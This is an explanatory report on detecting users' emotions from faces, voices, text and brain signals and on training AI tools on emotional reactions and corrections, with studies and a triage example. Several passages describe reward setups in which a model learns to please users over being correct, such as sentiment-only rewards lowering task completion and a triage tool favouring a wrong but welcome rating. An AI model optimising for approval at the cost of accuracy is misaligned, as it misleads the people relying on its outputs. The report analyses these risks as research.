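For speech, software typically cuts the recording into very short slices and measures the pitch and loudness of each. It uses the sequence of slices to work out timing, such as how fast the person speaks and how long they pause. Older systems passed summaries of these measurements to a classifier. Newer ones use a neural network that learns which features matter directly from the sound.

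In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained one voice model and two text models on podcast clips that listeners had scored for valence and arousal. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The voice model reached 0.65 for arousal on new podcast clips, about twice the text models' scores. The text models did better on valence in recordings of unscripted speech, reaching 0.62 and 0.64 against the voice model's 0.42. A raised voice shows that someone is worked up, but the words are often needed to tell whether they are pleased or angry.

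### From face to a label

Many face-reading systems use action units, small visible movements that each correspond to a muscle or group of muscles. Action unit 4 lowers the brows, 6 raises the cheeks and 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. The units come from the Facial Action Coding System, which describes movements but not what they mean, so inferring emotion takes a further step. In one common scheme, 6 and 12 together count as happiness, and 4, 5, 7 and 23 (lowered brows, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips) count as anger.

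*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed how well software detects facial movements. The software agreed with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing pictures, but accuracy fell below 83% in a 2017 contest on everyday pictures.

Other systems infer emotion directly from a picture. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, list an accuracy of 89% for a leading model on one standard collection of photographs and 66% for another model on AffectNet, a harder collection. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports 66.4% for a different model on AffectNet. These percentages measure how often the models agreed with the people who labelled the photographs, and those people did not know what the person pictured felt. Khan and Stinson also judged that 46.5%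 of a sample from AffectNet and 35.3% of a sample from the other collection were posed, so the scores may be a poor guide to how well a model would read a tired nurse glancing at a screen.

### Whether the label matches the feeling

The same expression can accompany different feelings, and one feeling can show in different ways. Barrett and colleagues' review, the classic statement of this problem, cites an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in only 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Smiles are no more reliable. In one study, only 8 of 55 judo winners produced the kind of smile that supposedly marks real happiness, and all eight were interacting with other people at the time.

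Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when concentrating. The second fact is the bigger problem for a system that watches people work. Suppose a user is angry 5% of the time, scowls during 25% of that time, and scowls in concentration during 5% of the remaining time. Only the 25% comes from research. Scowls then take up 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 6% of the time, and the user is angry during only about a fifth of them.

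Newer systems have the same difficulty. Dragut and colleagues found that their participants kept serious, concentrated faces even when they felt positive, which misled the face-reading software. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) tested a model that describes people's emotions from images of them working with a robot. Its descriptions scored 0.860 for similarity in meaning to human observers' descriptions, but in a second study they scored only 0.693 for similarity to participants' own reports. Some of that gap may come from faulty memory, since participants reported their feelings after the task.

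El-Tawil and colleagues measured the same gap for voice and text. In the unscripted recordings, speakers rated their own feelings after talking for about two minutes, and observers rated short segments.

| Model and scale | Agreement with observers | Agreement with the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Voice model, arousal | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Voice model, valence | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Text model (Longformer), arousal | 0.11 | 0.08 |
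| Text model (Longformer), valence | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because one rating for two minutes of speech can't capture every change of mood. But the human observers did no better. When averaged over a whole recording, their ratings agreed with the speakers' at only 0.35 for valence and not at all for arousal. A better model trained on observers' labels would therefore mostly reproduce the observers' mistakes.

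People also have trouble inferring emotion from written messages. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in customer-service conversations labelled their own emotions, and outsiders labelled the same messages. Agreement was about 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Self-reports are imperfect too. Barrett and colleagues note that people may be unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words, and that no bodily measurement reliably identifies one. In anger, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from speakers misreporting their own emotions, but there is no better standard than self-reports.

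### Differences between groups

Khan and Stinson ran two face-reading models on photographs of people whom observers had sorted by race, then examined a sample of the results. Among faces the models labelled with a negative emotion, 23.4% of those seen as white were smiling, compared with 33% of those seen as Black, 35.6% of those seen as East Asian and 37.7% of those seen as Southeast Asian. For neutral faces, the figures were 32.7% for white, 51.2% for Black and 53.9% for Indian. The gap was also larger for darker skin.

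These are shares of the negative labels, so they don't give the chance that a particular smiling person will get one. Still, they suggest that negative labels are less reliable for some groups. A system trained on them could penalise good recommendations because of the user's group. Under-representation may be part of the cause, since only 4% of the images sampled from the two training collections showed the darkest skin tones. *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection* (2025) notes that earlier research found gaps by gender and ethnicity in detecting action units, so the problem may begin before any emotion is labelled.

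*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) compared recent speech models and found that the gap in accuracy between male and female speakers depended on the model and the language. Emotion was generally easiest to recognise in English and hardest in Japanese. Adding a second kind of input to the sound often improved accuracy but did not reliably narrow the gender gap. Older people are scarce in the training data. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a count in which only five of 92 speech datasets included anyone aged 65 or over.

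Analysing the words instead of the sound doesn't avoid this, because software has to transcribe the speech first. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested models that process text, images, sound and video. Their accuracy on audio tasks, including transcription, differed widely by age, gender and language. The gaps were smaller for images and video. The tests didn't cover emotion.

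Culture affects how people interpret a face as well as how they move it. Western researchers usually treat a wide-eyed, gasping face as fear, but Barrett and colleagues report that Maori people in New Zealand and Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read it as a threat. Disability may also lead to errors, and Schuchert and Holz (2026) warn in *Aura* that their face-reading system could misinterpret people with facial paralysis or reduced facial movement. They tested it on 20 people, mostly students, and didn't measure the size of this effect.

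### What context and calibration add

People don't judge faces in isolation either, so it may be unfair to expect software to. Barrett told Northeastern University that anyone interpreting a face should also consider the situation, the body and the voice. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, viewers judged photographs of actors differently when they also had a description of the scene, but this doesn't show that the added context made their judgements correct.

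Better evidence comes from studies that compare labels with what users report. In the robot study, analysing the conversation was significantly more reliable than analysing the face. El-Tawil and colleagues also had a language model rate how significant each recording was to the speaker, from 1 to 5. Agreement between the same model's estimates of valence and the speakers' own ratings was 0.8 for recordings at level 5, but about zero at levels 1 and 2. Much of what people say to a work tool is probably closer to the bottom of that scale, although a nurse who thinks a rating has endangered a patient would be an exception.

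Calibration means comparing users with their own usual face or voice instead of with an average person's. Anatomy is a good reason to do this. Barrett and colleagues point out that people differ in the size and arrangement of their facial muscles and in the bones underneath, and that some people lack certain muscles. Calibration could stop software from treating naturally low brows as a permanent scowl, but it can't establish whether a particular scowl means anger or concentration.

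### The cause of the feeling

Even a correct label doesn't identify what the feeling is about. The nurse may be annoyed by the queue or the news, not the triage tool. In the robot study, Dragut and colleagues instructed the robot to steer conversations towards a chosen emotion, sometimes sadness or disgust. A user who ended up sad might therefore have been talking to a robot that was working as intended, and a developer who counted that sadness as disapproval would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

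Timing gives some evidence of what a user is annoyed about. Annoyance that begins two seconds after a rating appears is more likely to be about the rating than annoyance that was there all morning. Words are stronger evidence, because "that pulse reading is wrong" identifies the problem in a way that a sigh doesn't. Developers can also compare groups. If they randomly assign nurses to two versions of the tool, both groups should have equally long queues and equally bad news on average, so a difference in annoyance probably comes from the tool. This comparison can show which version is worse, but not which individual ratings were at fault. Developers who want to use emotional reactions as a reward for single outputs, including reactions measured from brain signals, would need to know what caused the reaction in every example.

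### Adapting the reply without retraining

*Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (Feng, Fleig et al., 2026) used facial cues to adapt the replies of AI tutors built on three language models. Software estimated eight action units from a video of the student's face and translated them into a phrase such as "slightly knits eyebrows and moderately widens eyes and strongly smiles". The system added this phrase before the tutor's prompt, without changing the model's weights.

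Five people compared the face-aware tutors' replies with those of text-only tutors, scoring each comparison from −1 to 1. For responsiveness to the student's expression, the average favoured the face-aware tutor with all three models, by 0.17 to 0.51. The raters found no loss of clarity. However, the students were simulated, with a language model choosing each reaction from videos of real people imitating set expressions. The study therefore couldn't show whether the tutor had understood a real student's feelings or helped anyone learn.

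Schuchert and Holz tested Aura, which converts webcam images into seven emotion probabilities and then into estimates of whether the user is engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. Aura can switch to a simpler or shorter style partway through an answer. Participants spent an average of 73 seconds per interaction with Aura, compared with 93 for GPT-4o and 100 for the unmodified Llama-3 model on which Aura is built. Their quiz scores were about the same with all three. But the study didn't test a version that changed style without using facial expressions, so shorter answers alone might explain the difference in time.

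Using a doubtful emotion label to adapt a reply is safer than training on it. If an AI tutor mistakes concentration for confusion, the student gets one unnecessary explanation, but training on that mistake can affect every later user.

### Design choices

For most decision-support tools, text is the best channel to start with because it is often already in the log and is most likely to reveal the cause. A camera or microphone adds information about people who say little, but it also records patients and colleagues and brings the group differences described above. Consent and legal limits may rule it out.

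A valence score is usually enough if developers only need to know whether a reaction is positive or negative, and it avoids some arbitrary choices between categories. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) found that anger and disgust overlap heavily on continuous scales, and questions whether "neutral" should be a category at all. Categories are more useful when each calls for a different response. For example, Aura gives a confused user an example and a bored one a summary, which it couldn't do with only a score for unpleasantness.

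A single threshold for everyone is simple, but it relies on somebody's idea of a normal face. Feng and colleagues set theirs partly by trying the software on themselves. They count a brow-lowering score above 1.0 as "slightly knits eyebrows", so a student whose relaxed face scores 1.2 would appear to be frowning in every lesson. A personal threshold would fix that, but it requires collecting and storing a baseline for each user. Whatever the threshold, it helps to respond only to signals that last. Aura smooths its estimates over time and leaves at least three seconds between changes of style, so that a blink doesn't trigger one.

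The remaining choice is whether to ask the user. According to a developer whom Tangermann quotes, the leaked Claude Code software does this for Anthropic's own employees. When one seems frustrated, it asks them to share the transcript, in effect "hey you seem upset, wanna file a bug report?" The emotional cue is then used only to decide when to ask, and the transcript can show what went wrong. A triage tool could ask "Was that about this rating?", with a one-click answer. It would have to ask rarely, because users would soon tire of a prompt that appeared whenever they were annoyed. It should also ask at some randomly chosen moments when the user seems calm, to get feedback from people who don't show their emotions.

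## Using emotional reactions as reward

Developers can also use emotional cues directly as a training reward. They have to decide how long to watch for a reaction, how to score it, which output the score applies to, and how much weight to give it relative to the task's own reward. Most research on these choices uses video games, simulated robots and chatbots.

### From a reaction to a number

Only reactions within a set window after the AI's output count. In a chat, the window usually covers the user's next message, while for facial expressions or brain recordings it often lasts about two seconds. Software then scores the reaction, for example as +1 for pleased, 0 for neutral or −1 for displeased, or as the probability that the user thought the output was wrong.

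The score then has to be linked to an output. People take time to react, so a user may be frowning at something that has already left the screen. A method called TAMER, described below, handles this with a probability density *f* for the delay between an action and the reaction to it. If an action began *b* seconds before the reaction and ended *a* seconds before it, its share of the credit is

credit = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken from *a* to *b*.

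*Deep TAMER* (2017), a later version, treats every reaction delay from 0.28 to 4 seconds as equally likely. Suppose a triage tool replaces one patient's rating, which has been on screen for several seconds, with the next patient's, and the nurse frowns 1.28 seconds later. The cause could lie anywhere in a 3.72-second window, and the new rating was on screen for only the last second of it. The method therefore attributes 27% of the frown to the new rating and 73% to the old one. This assumes that the nurse was frowning at one of the two ratings, which timing can't establish.

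The last choice is the weight. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use a formula that works for any cue that software can turn into a probability:

*R* = *r*task + *w*(0.5 − *p*)

Here *r*task is the task's own reward, *p* is the estimated probability that the person thought the output was wrong, and *w* is the weight. An estimate of 0.5 is uninformative, so it adds nothing to the reward.

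Suppose the triage tool correctly rates a patient "urgent" when the nurse has no free beds, and the nurse's expression gives *p* = 0.8. "Routine" would have been wrong, but the nurse would have welcomed it, giving *p* = 0.2. The right rating scores 1 in a later review, and the wrong one scores −1. With *w* = 1, "urgent" gets a total reward of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and "routine" gets −1 + 0.3 = −0.7. The right rating gets the higher reward unless *w* exceeds about 3.3.

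Developers can also combine policies instead of rewards. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a system that trains one model on the task's reward and another on human feedback, then acts on a weighted average of the two policies.

### From button presses to faces

In early work, people gave feedback by pressing buttons. Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. In TAMER, a person watches software perform a task and signals approval or disapproval. The software learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each situation, and takes the action with the most positive predicted feedback. When the trainer gives no feedback, the model doesn't change, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied.

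Knox and Stone left out the task's reward so that the trainer alone would control what the software learned. They argued that an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects, so feedback given within seconds can serve as a direct label for the action. This is plausible for Tetris, one of their tasks, where a good player can see at once that a badly placed piece will cause trouble. Knox and Stone later added the task's reward to the method in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010).

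Training this way is fast. In a version of the video game Super Mario, a TAMER player reached 120 points in 12 games, while a standard reinforcement learning method needed about 500 games. With *Deep TAMER*, people took 15 minutes to train software to play a bowling game, and for six of the nine trainers, the software ended up playing better than they did. People can therefore give useful feedback on tasks that the software does better than they do.

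People who train an AI with feedback buttons press them often at first and rarely later. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether facial expressions could supply feedback when button presses became rare. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 used buttons to train an AI agent to play Mario for up to 15 minutes while a camera filmed them. The researchers kept the data from 498 of them. They told some visitors that their expressions would also train the agent, though only the buttons did, and showed some a leaderboard of their family's or friends' scores.

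A neural network then used two seconds of video around each press to predict whether the press was positive or negative. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| What visitors experienced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Buttons only | 66% |
| Told that their expressions would count | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Accuracy was highest among people who had reasons to exaggerate. Staff using a work tool are more like the first group. The researchers also replayed the recorded sessions, replacing the button presses with the predicted feedback. In the first three groups, Mario learned only slightly better than from random feedback. In the fourth, the score reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when every prediction of positive or negative feedback was correct. The buttons helped even here, since each press marked when the network should read an expression. A system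 without buttons would also have to identify which expressions were reactions to the game.

### Reactions from people who aren't teaching

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied people who didn't know that their reactions might train anything. Seventeen observers, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi that earned them $6 for each passenger and cost them $1 for each roadblock it hit and $5 for each parked car.

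EMPATHIC trains a network to map face and head movements directly to a task statistic (a measure of how well the task is going), without first labeling the emotion. Here the statistic was which of the three rewards the taxi had just received. This avoids assuming what an expression means, which matters because observers smiled a lot, but their smiles weren't strongly linked to either good or bad events. Reactions tended to occur between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, as people could see some events coming. A method that links reactions only to earlier events would attribute an anticipatory grimace to the wrong action.

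The network ranked the three events significantly better than chance on recordings the researchers had held back. The task is hard for people too, and only one of six researchers clearly beat chance when ranking the events by watching the observers' faces. In a live test with ten new observers, the taxi used their reactions to update its estimate of which events were good, and in nine sessions it earned more than a taxi driving at random.

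The mapping also carried over to a robot sorting cans for recycling. Averaged over viewers, its ranking of eight robot movements had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to work tools. The observers only watched, and the payments ensured that anything bad for the task was also bad for them. Reactions to the $1 and $5 losses were also very similar. A hospital tool would need to distinguish a nuisance from a dangerous mistake, and it may not be able to do that from facial expressions.

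### The user's next message

Chatbot logs offer far more data than laboratory studies. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies by Meta's chatbot BlenderBot. They labelled each reply good or bad according to the user's next message, and trained a classifier to predict the label before the user answered. They then had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies and used the classifier to choose one, without changing BlenderBot's weights.

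Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked the replies for undesirable behaviour. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons the new version won minus the percentage the original won.

| What counted as a good sign in the user's next message | Lead | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
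| Any message at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive or neutral sentiment, at least 5 words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive sentiment, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joy, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the leads for 20 words and for joy were significant at the 5% level. Rewarding long messages gave the largest lead but also made the chatbot less friendly, possibly because people write more when provoked. Rewarding joy halved the share of controversial replies but raised the share that asked for off-topic information from 3% to 8%. Pang and colleagues also warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects too. They did not test the new versions with users, so the study doesn't show how people would respond over time.

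A reward based on sentiment can also conflict with the task. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained LUSTER, an assistant that searches a database and makes bookings. LUSTER is closer to decision support than a small-talk chatbot is, but it was trained with simulated users.

At each turn, LUSTER produced several replies to the same message, and the simulated user reacted to each. The researchers scored each reaction −1, 0 or 1, then subtracted the group's average and divided by the group's spread. A reply earned a reward only if it pleased the user more than the alternatives did, so a user who was already angry didn't make every reply look bad. This largely separates the effect of a reply from the user's existing mood, but a real user can't react afresh to several replies to the same message.

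| Reward used in training | Tasks completed | Average sentiment (−1 to 1) | Details left out or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (version without emotion features) | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| Sentiment only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

With sentiment as the only reward, the simulated users were happiest but completed the fewest tasks. Combining the sentiment and success rewards worked best, though the success reward alone produced most of the gain in completed tasks. Training on sentiment alone doesn't always reduce task completion. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a weaker language model, it raised completion from 47.2% to 49.8%.

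*EmoLLM* (2026) uses a similar safeguard, pairing a reward for predicted improvement in the user's emotional state with one for factual and logical consistency.

### Brain responses to errors

An error-related potential is an involuntary change in the brain's electrical activity that occurs when a person notices an error, including one made by a machine. Electroencephalography (EEG) can record it through electrodes on the scalp. It is attractive as feedback because the person doesn't have to press, say or show anything.

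A program called a decoder turns the recording into a probability. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), software kept only frequencies between 1 and 20 cycles per second and cut the signal into two-second pieces aligned with the robot's actions. A small neural network, trained on pieces labelled "error" or "no error", then estimated the probability *p* of an error response. The reward was 1 − *p*, added to rewards and penalties from the task. The researchers trained each person's decoder on other people's recordings and reported accuracies mostly between 70% and 90%.

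A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting obstacles. Late in training, it succeeded 39% of the time with the brain signal, 54% of the time with a detailed reward that the researchers had designed by hand, and never with just a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions. Of the three weights the researchers tried (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7), the largest worked best.

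The best weight was different in the experiment by Kim, Shin and Jang, which used the formula above. Success rose from 22% without brain feedback to 37% at a weight of 0.3, then fell to 14% at 0.5. The arm also had the fewest collisions at 0.5, and the researchers suggest that it had become too cautious. Success rates varied so much between runs that small differences mean little. The two studies used different formulas, so their weights aren't directly comparable. A developer would have to find a suitable weight for each new task.

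Both studies used the same public recordings of 12 people who had watched a different, real robot and never saw the simulated arm. The results therefore suggest that software can learn from an error signal this noisy, but they don't show that people watching the simulated arm would produce such a signal.

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded people's brain responses when the car ahead braked without warning in a virtual reality driving task. They recruited 32 people and excluded 12 for motion sickness or lack of engagement. They measured the P3, which peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds after something unexpected. It reflects surprise and mental effort, so it isn't strictly an error signal.

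A network learned to predict from images of the road whether a scene would produce a strong P3. It was 82% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The driving software was then trained without further EEG, losing up to one point for scenes predicted to produce a strong P3 and 100 points for a collision.

In the braking test, the software scored 79 out of 100. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 16, and a reward model trained on 2,000 human comparisons of driving clips scored 66. For left turns across traffic, the scores were 57, 45 and 49, in the same order. Each score is an average over five training runs, and results varied widely between runs. The predictor works only for the kind of scene it was trained on.

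### How far this reaches decision support

There appears to be no controlled study of a decision-support tool trained in real use on its users' emotional cues. Such training could plausibly work technically, since software in the experiments above learned from signals that were wrong a fifth or a third of the time. But in most of those experiments, a person could see almost immediately whether an action was good and had no reason to dislike a good one.

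In decision support, outcomes often become known only after the user has reacted. A nurse who frowns at a triage rating is reacting to what they expect to happen, and the patient's condition an hour later may show that they were wrong. Late outcomes also change the effect of the weight on emotional rewards. In the earlier example, "urgent" earned 0.7 and "routine" earned −0.7 because a review had settled every case. Suppose the hospital reviews only one case in ten and the task reward is 0 for the others. With the same weight of 1, "urgent" earns 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 on average and "routine" earns −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, so training favours the wrong rating. To prevent this, the hospital would have to keep the weight below about 0.33 or use emotional rewards only in cases with a known outcome.

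A radiologist's annoyance at a false alarm is better evidence than a museum visitor's frown at Mario, because the radiologist knows what the image should show. But a second opinion is most valuable when it catches something the expert missed, and the expert may well then think the tool is wrong. The driving study penalised surprise, which makes sense for a car that should avoid sudden danger, but doing the same in a diagnostic tool could suppress the unexpected findings that doctors most need to see.

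Emotional reactions are hardest to use as reward when the news is bad, because a correct warning of cancer can upset a doctor more than a false reassurance. If the reaction is the only reward, changing its weight does not fix this. It is safer to use emotional cues to choose between outputs with the same content, such as two wordings of one warning, and to use outcomes or expert review to determine the content. A more pleasant wording may still be easier to ignore, so developers would need to check that users act on it.

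Before any training, a developer could adapt EMPATHIC's first stage. Experts would use the tool on old cases with known outcomes while software recorded their reactions. The test should include plenty of correct but unwelcome outputs and wrong but reassuring ones. If the reactions can't be used to distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones in those cases, they shouldn't affect the tool's recommendations.

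## Training on what a correction says

Training on a frown or a rating can only make an output more or less likely. A correction also contains information about what the output should have been, and developers can train on that information in several ways. The method they choose affects what the model learns and how many users the change reaches.

### Three records from one correction

In the triage example, the nurse changed "urgent" to "routine" and typed "ran from the car park, pulse normal after ten minutes' rest". A developer could make three records from this.

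| Record | What it contains | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected example | The patient's data, with "routine" as the right output | Fine-tuning makes "routine" more probable for similar patients, whoever the nurse is |
| Preference pair | The same data, with "routine" marked as better than "urgent" | Training makes "routine" more probable relative to "urgent", again for everyone |
| Personal instruction | "Show this nurse earlier pulse readings next to the latest one" | Software adds the sentence to the tool's prompt when this nurse logs in, and the weights stay the same |

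For the first two records, the developer needs to choose the input as carefully as the label. The tool based "urgent" on a single fast pulse reading. If the developer pairs that original input with "routine", the tool learns that a fast pulse is harmless, which the nurse never said. The developer can avoid this by adding the second, normal reading to the input, or by keeping the original input and having someone write a better output for it, such as "measure the pulse again after ten minutes' rest".

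The personal instruction in the table changes only what the screen shows. Personal instructions should not change the rating, because a patient should get the same rating whichever nurse is on duty.

### Direct preference optimisation

The usual way to train on preference pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023. It needs no separate reward model. For each pair, training reduces a loss, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, write in this form:

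loss = −log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / πref(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / πref(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

- *x* is the input, *y*⁺ is the chosen output and *y*⁻ is the rejected one.
- π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to an output. πref(*y* | *x*) is the probability from a frozen reference model, usually a copy made before this training began.
- Each logarithm measures how much training has changed the probability of that output. It is zero at the start, positive if the output has become more probable and negative if it has become less so.
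- β is a number the developer chooses. It controls how far the model moves from the reference before the loss stops pushing it.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), which turns the difference into a probability. This is the formula that reward models use for pairs, with β times the logarithm in place of each output's score.
- The outer −log makes the loss small when that probability is close to one.

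For the nurse's pair, both logarithms are zero before training, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training raises the probability of "routine" from 30% to 45% and lowers that of "urgent" from 70% to 55%. The logarithms are then 0.405 and −0.241, a difference of 0.647. If β is 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.661, so training keeps increasing the difference. If β is 1, the same shift lowers the loss to 0.421, and the pressure to increase the difference weakens sooner.

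The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If a tool chooses between two ratings, making one more probable makes the other less probable. But with longer texts, the loss can fall even when both the chosen and the rejected version become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. If a user accepts a draft unchanged, the chosen and rejected outputs are identical, so the two terms cancel and the model learns nothing. Supervised fine-tuning would treat the accepted draft as a good example.

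### Learning from edits

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a user's edit to a draft provides three kinds of training data: the final text is an example to imitate, the final text and the draft form a preference pair, and the amount of editing is a quantity that training can reduce.

They compared methods using simulated users, played by a language model with hidden preferences such as "bullet points, brief". Thorough users edited each draft to meet every preference, while partial users edited for only some of them each time. After training on 10,000 emails or 20,000 summaries, the model wrote 200 new texts for a thorough user. The table shows how much editing these texts needed relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better.

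| Training method | Summaries, thorough users | Summaries, partial users | Emails, thorough users | Emails, partial users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on the final text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on draft and final text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Fine-tuning on summaries worked much better when users had fixed every fault, because a model that imitates a partly edited text also learns the faults that remain. DPO only requires the edited text to be better than the draft, so partial editing hurt it less. But in one of the four settings, users had to edit more after DPO training than with no training. Training on the sum of the fine-tuning and DPO losses was by far the best method for summaries but had no clear advantage for emails, so a developer would need to test the methods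 on their own task.

Misra and colleagues' theory assumes that users are more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse. This is reasonable when users edit emails to their own taste, but less so for medical decisions, where a user can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

#### Storing a preference instead of retraining

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had earlier used edits to write personal instructions. Their method never changes the model's weights:

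1. When a new task arrives, the software finds the most similar past tasks and the preferences it inferred from them.
2. A language model merges these into one description, such as "bullet points, concise".
3. The software adds the description to the prompt, and the model writes a draft.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the user changed a lot, the language model writes a new description that would explain the edits. If the user changed little, the software keeps the description it had used.
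6. The software stores the description with the task.

The software doesn't prompt the language model to explain very small edits, because the model would infer that the user had no preferences when the draft had already met them.

Across 200 tasks with a simulated user, the method reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Two simpler versions used one description of the user's preferences for all tasks, and their summaries needed more editing than those produced with no learning. The user wanted bullet points for encyclopedia articles and storytelling for news, so the method had to match preferences to similar tasks. A nurse may likewise want short explanations for minor injuries and full ones for chest pain.

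In a small test, three people edited 20 summaries to fit a preference they had been given. They left 60% of the method's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% when the model's prompt included the true preference.

The user can read and edit a stored description, but not a change to the model's weights. Gao and colleagues add that fine-tuning a model separately for each user is expensive and may invalidate the safety testing done before release.

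### Making pairs from complaints

Most complaints in a chat come without a corrected answer, so a developer has a rejected output but no chosen one. In DRIFT, the model being trained writes the chosen output. Wang and colleagues used WildFeedback, a set of real WildChat conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled users as satisfied or dissatisfied. About 12% of the 88,920 conversations showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction. In 491 cases, a dissatisfied user became satisfied after a revised answer.

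Training begins with those 491 pairs, in which the revised answer is the chosen output. Then, for each remaining complaint, the current model is given the whole conversation, including the complaint and an instruction to improve, and writes a new answer. DPO uses the new answer as the chosen output and the reply that drew the complaint as the rejected one. In the next round, the updated model writes new answers to replace the previous round's.

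| Measure | 7-billion-parameter model, before | After two rounds | 14-billion-parameter model, before | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench score (difficult requests from real users) | 48.7 | 51.7 | 55.1 | 58.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, % of answers preferred to a reference model's | 37.7 | 46.6 | 36.7 | 45.3 |
| The same, adjusted for answer length | 39.7 | 42.7 | 43.6 | 44.9 |

The adjusted gains are much smaller, so part of the improvement on AlpacaEval probably reflects longer answers. In a five-round run, the smaller model reached 52.5 on WildBench after the fourth round and fell to 51.2 after the fifth. A rival method, SPIN, used replies that had satisfied users as the chosen outputs and lowered the smaller model's score to 37.9 after two rounds.

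DRIFT never checks that the new answer is better than the old one. Two results also suggest that the content of the complaints mattered little. DRIFT did nearly as well when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint. With a standard dataset that contained no user complaints, the larger model scored 59.3 on WildBench, slightly above its best score with real complaints. Much of the gain may therefore come from teaching a model to prefer its own current answers to weaker ones from other models.

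DRIFT could easily fail on the triage tool's rating. The tool might produce "urgent" again when run a second time on the same patient, which would make the chosen and rejected outputs identical. It is better suited to the tool's written explanations, which can vary in many ways.

### Rescoring an answer after the user replies

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use a message's content without writing a new answer or forming a pair. Given the user's reply, a model can often identify what was wrong with its answer, and the method relies on this.

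1. The log supplies the conversation so far (*x*), the model's answer (*y*) and the user's next message (*o*).
2. The model calculates the probability of each token of the answer, given *x* and the tokens before it.
3. The software adds *o* to the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The model then calculates the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. The training signal for token *i* is the change in its log probability:

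   log π(*y*i | *x*, *o*, *y*before i) − log π(*y*i | *x*, *y*before i)

5. The signal takes the place of Ψ, the score in the policy gradient equation given earlier. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more probable and tokens with a negative signal less probable, now without *o* in the prompt.

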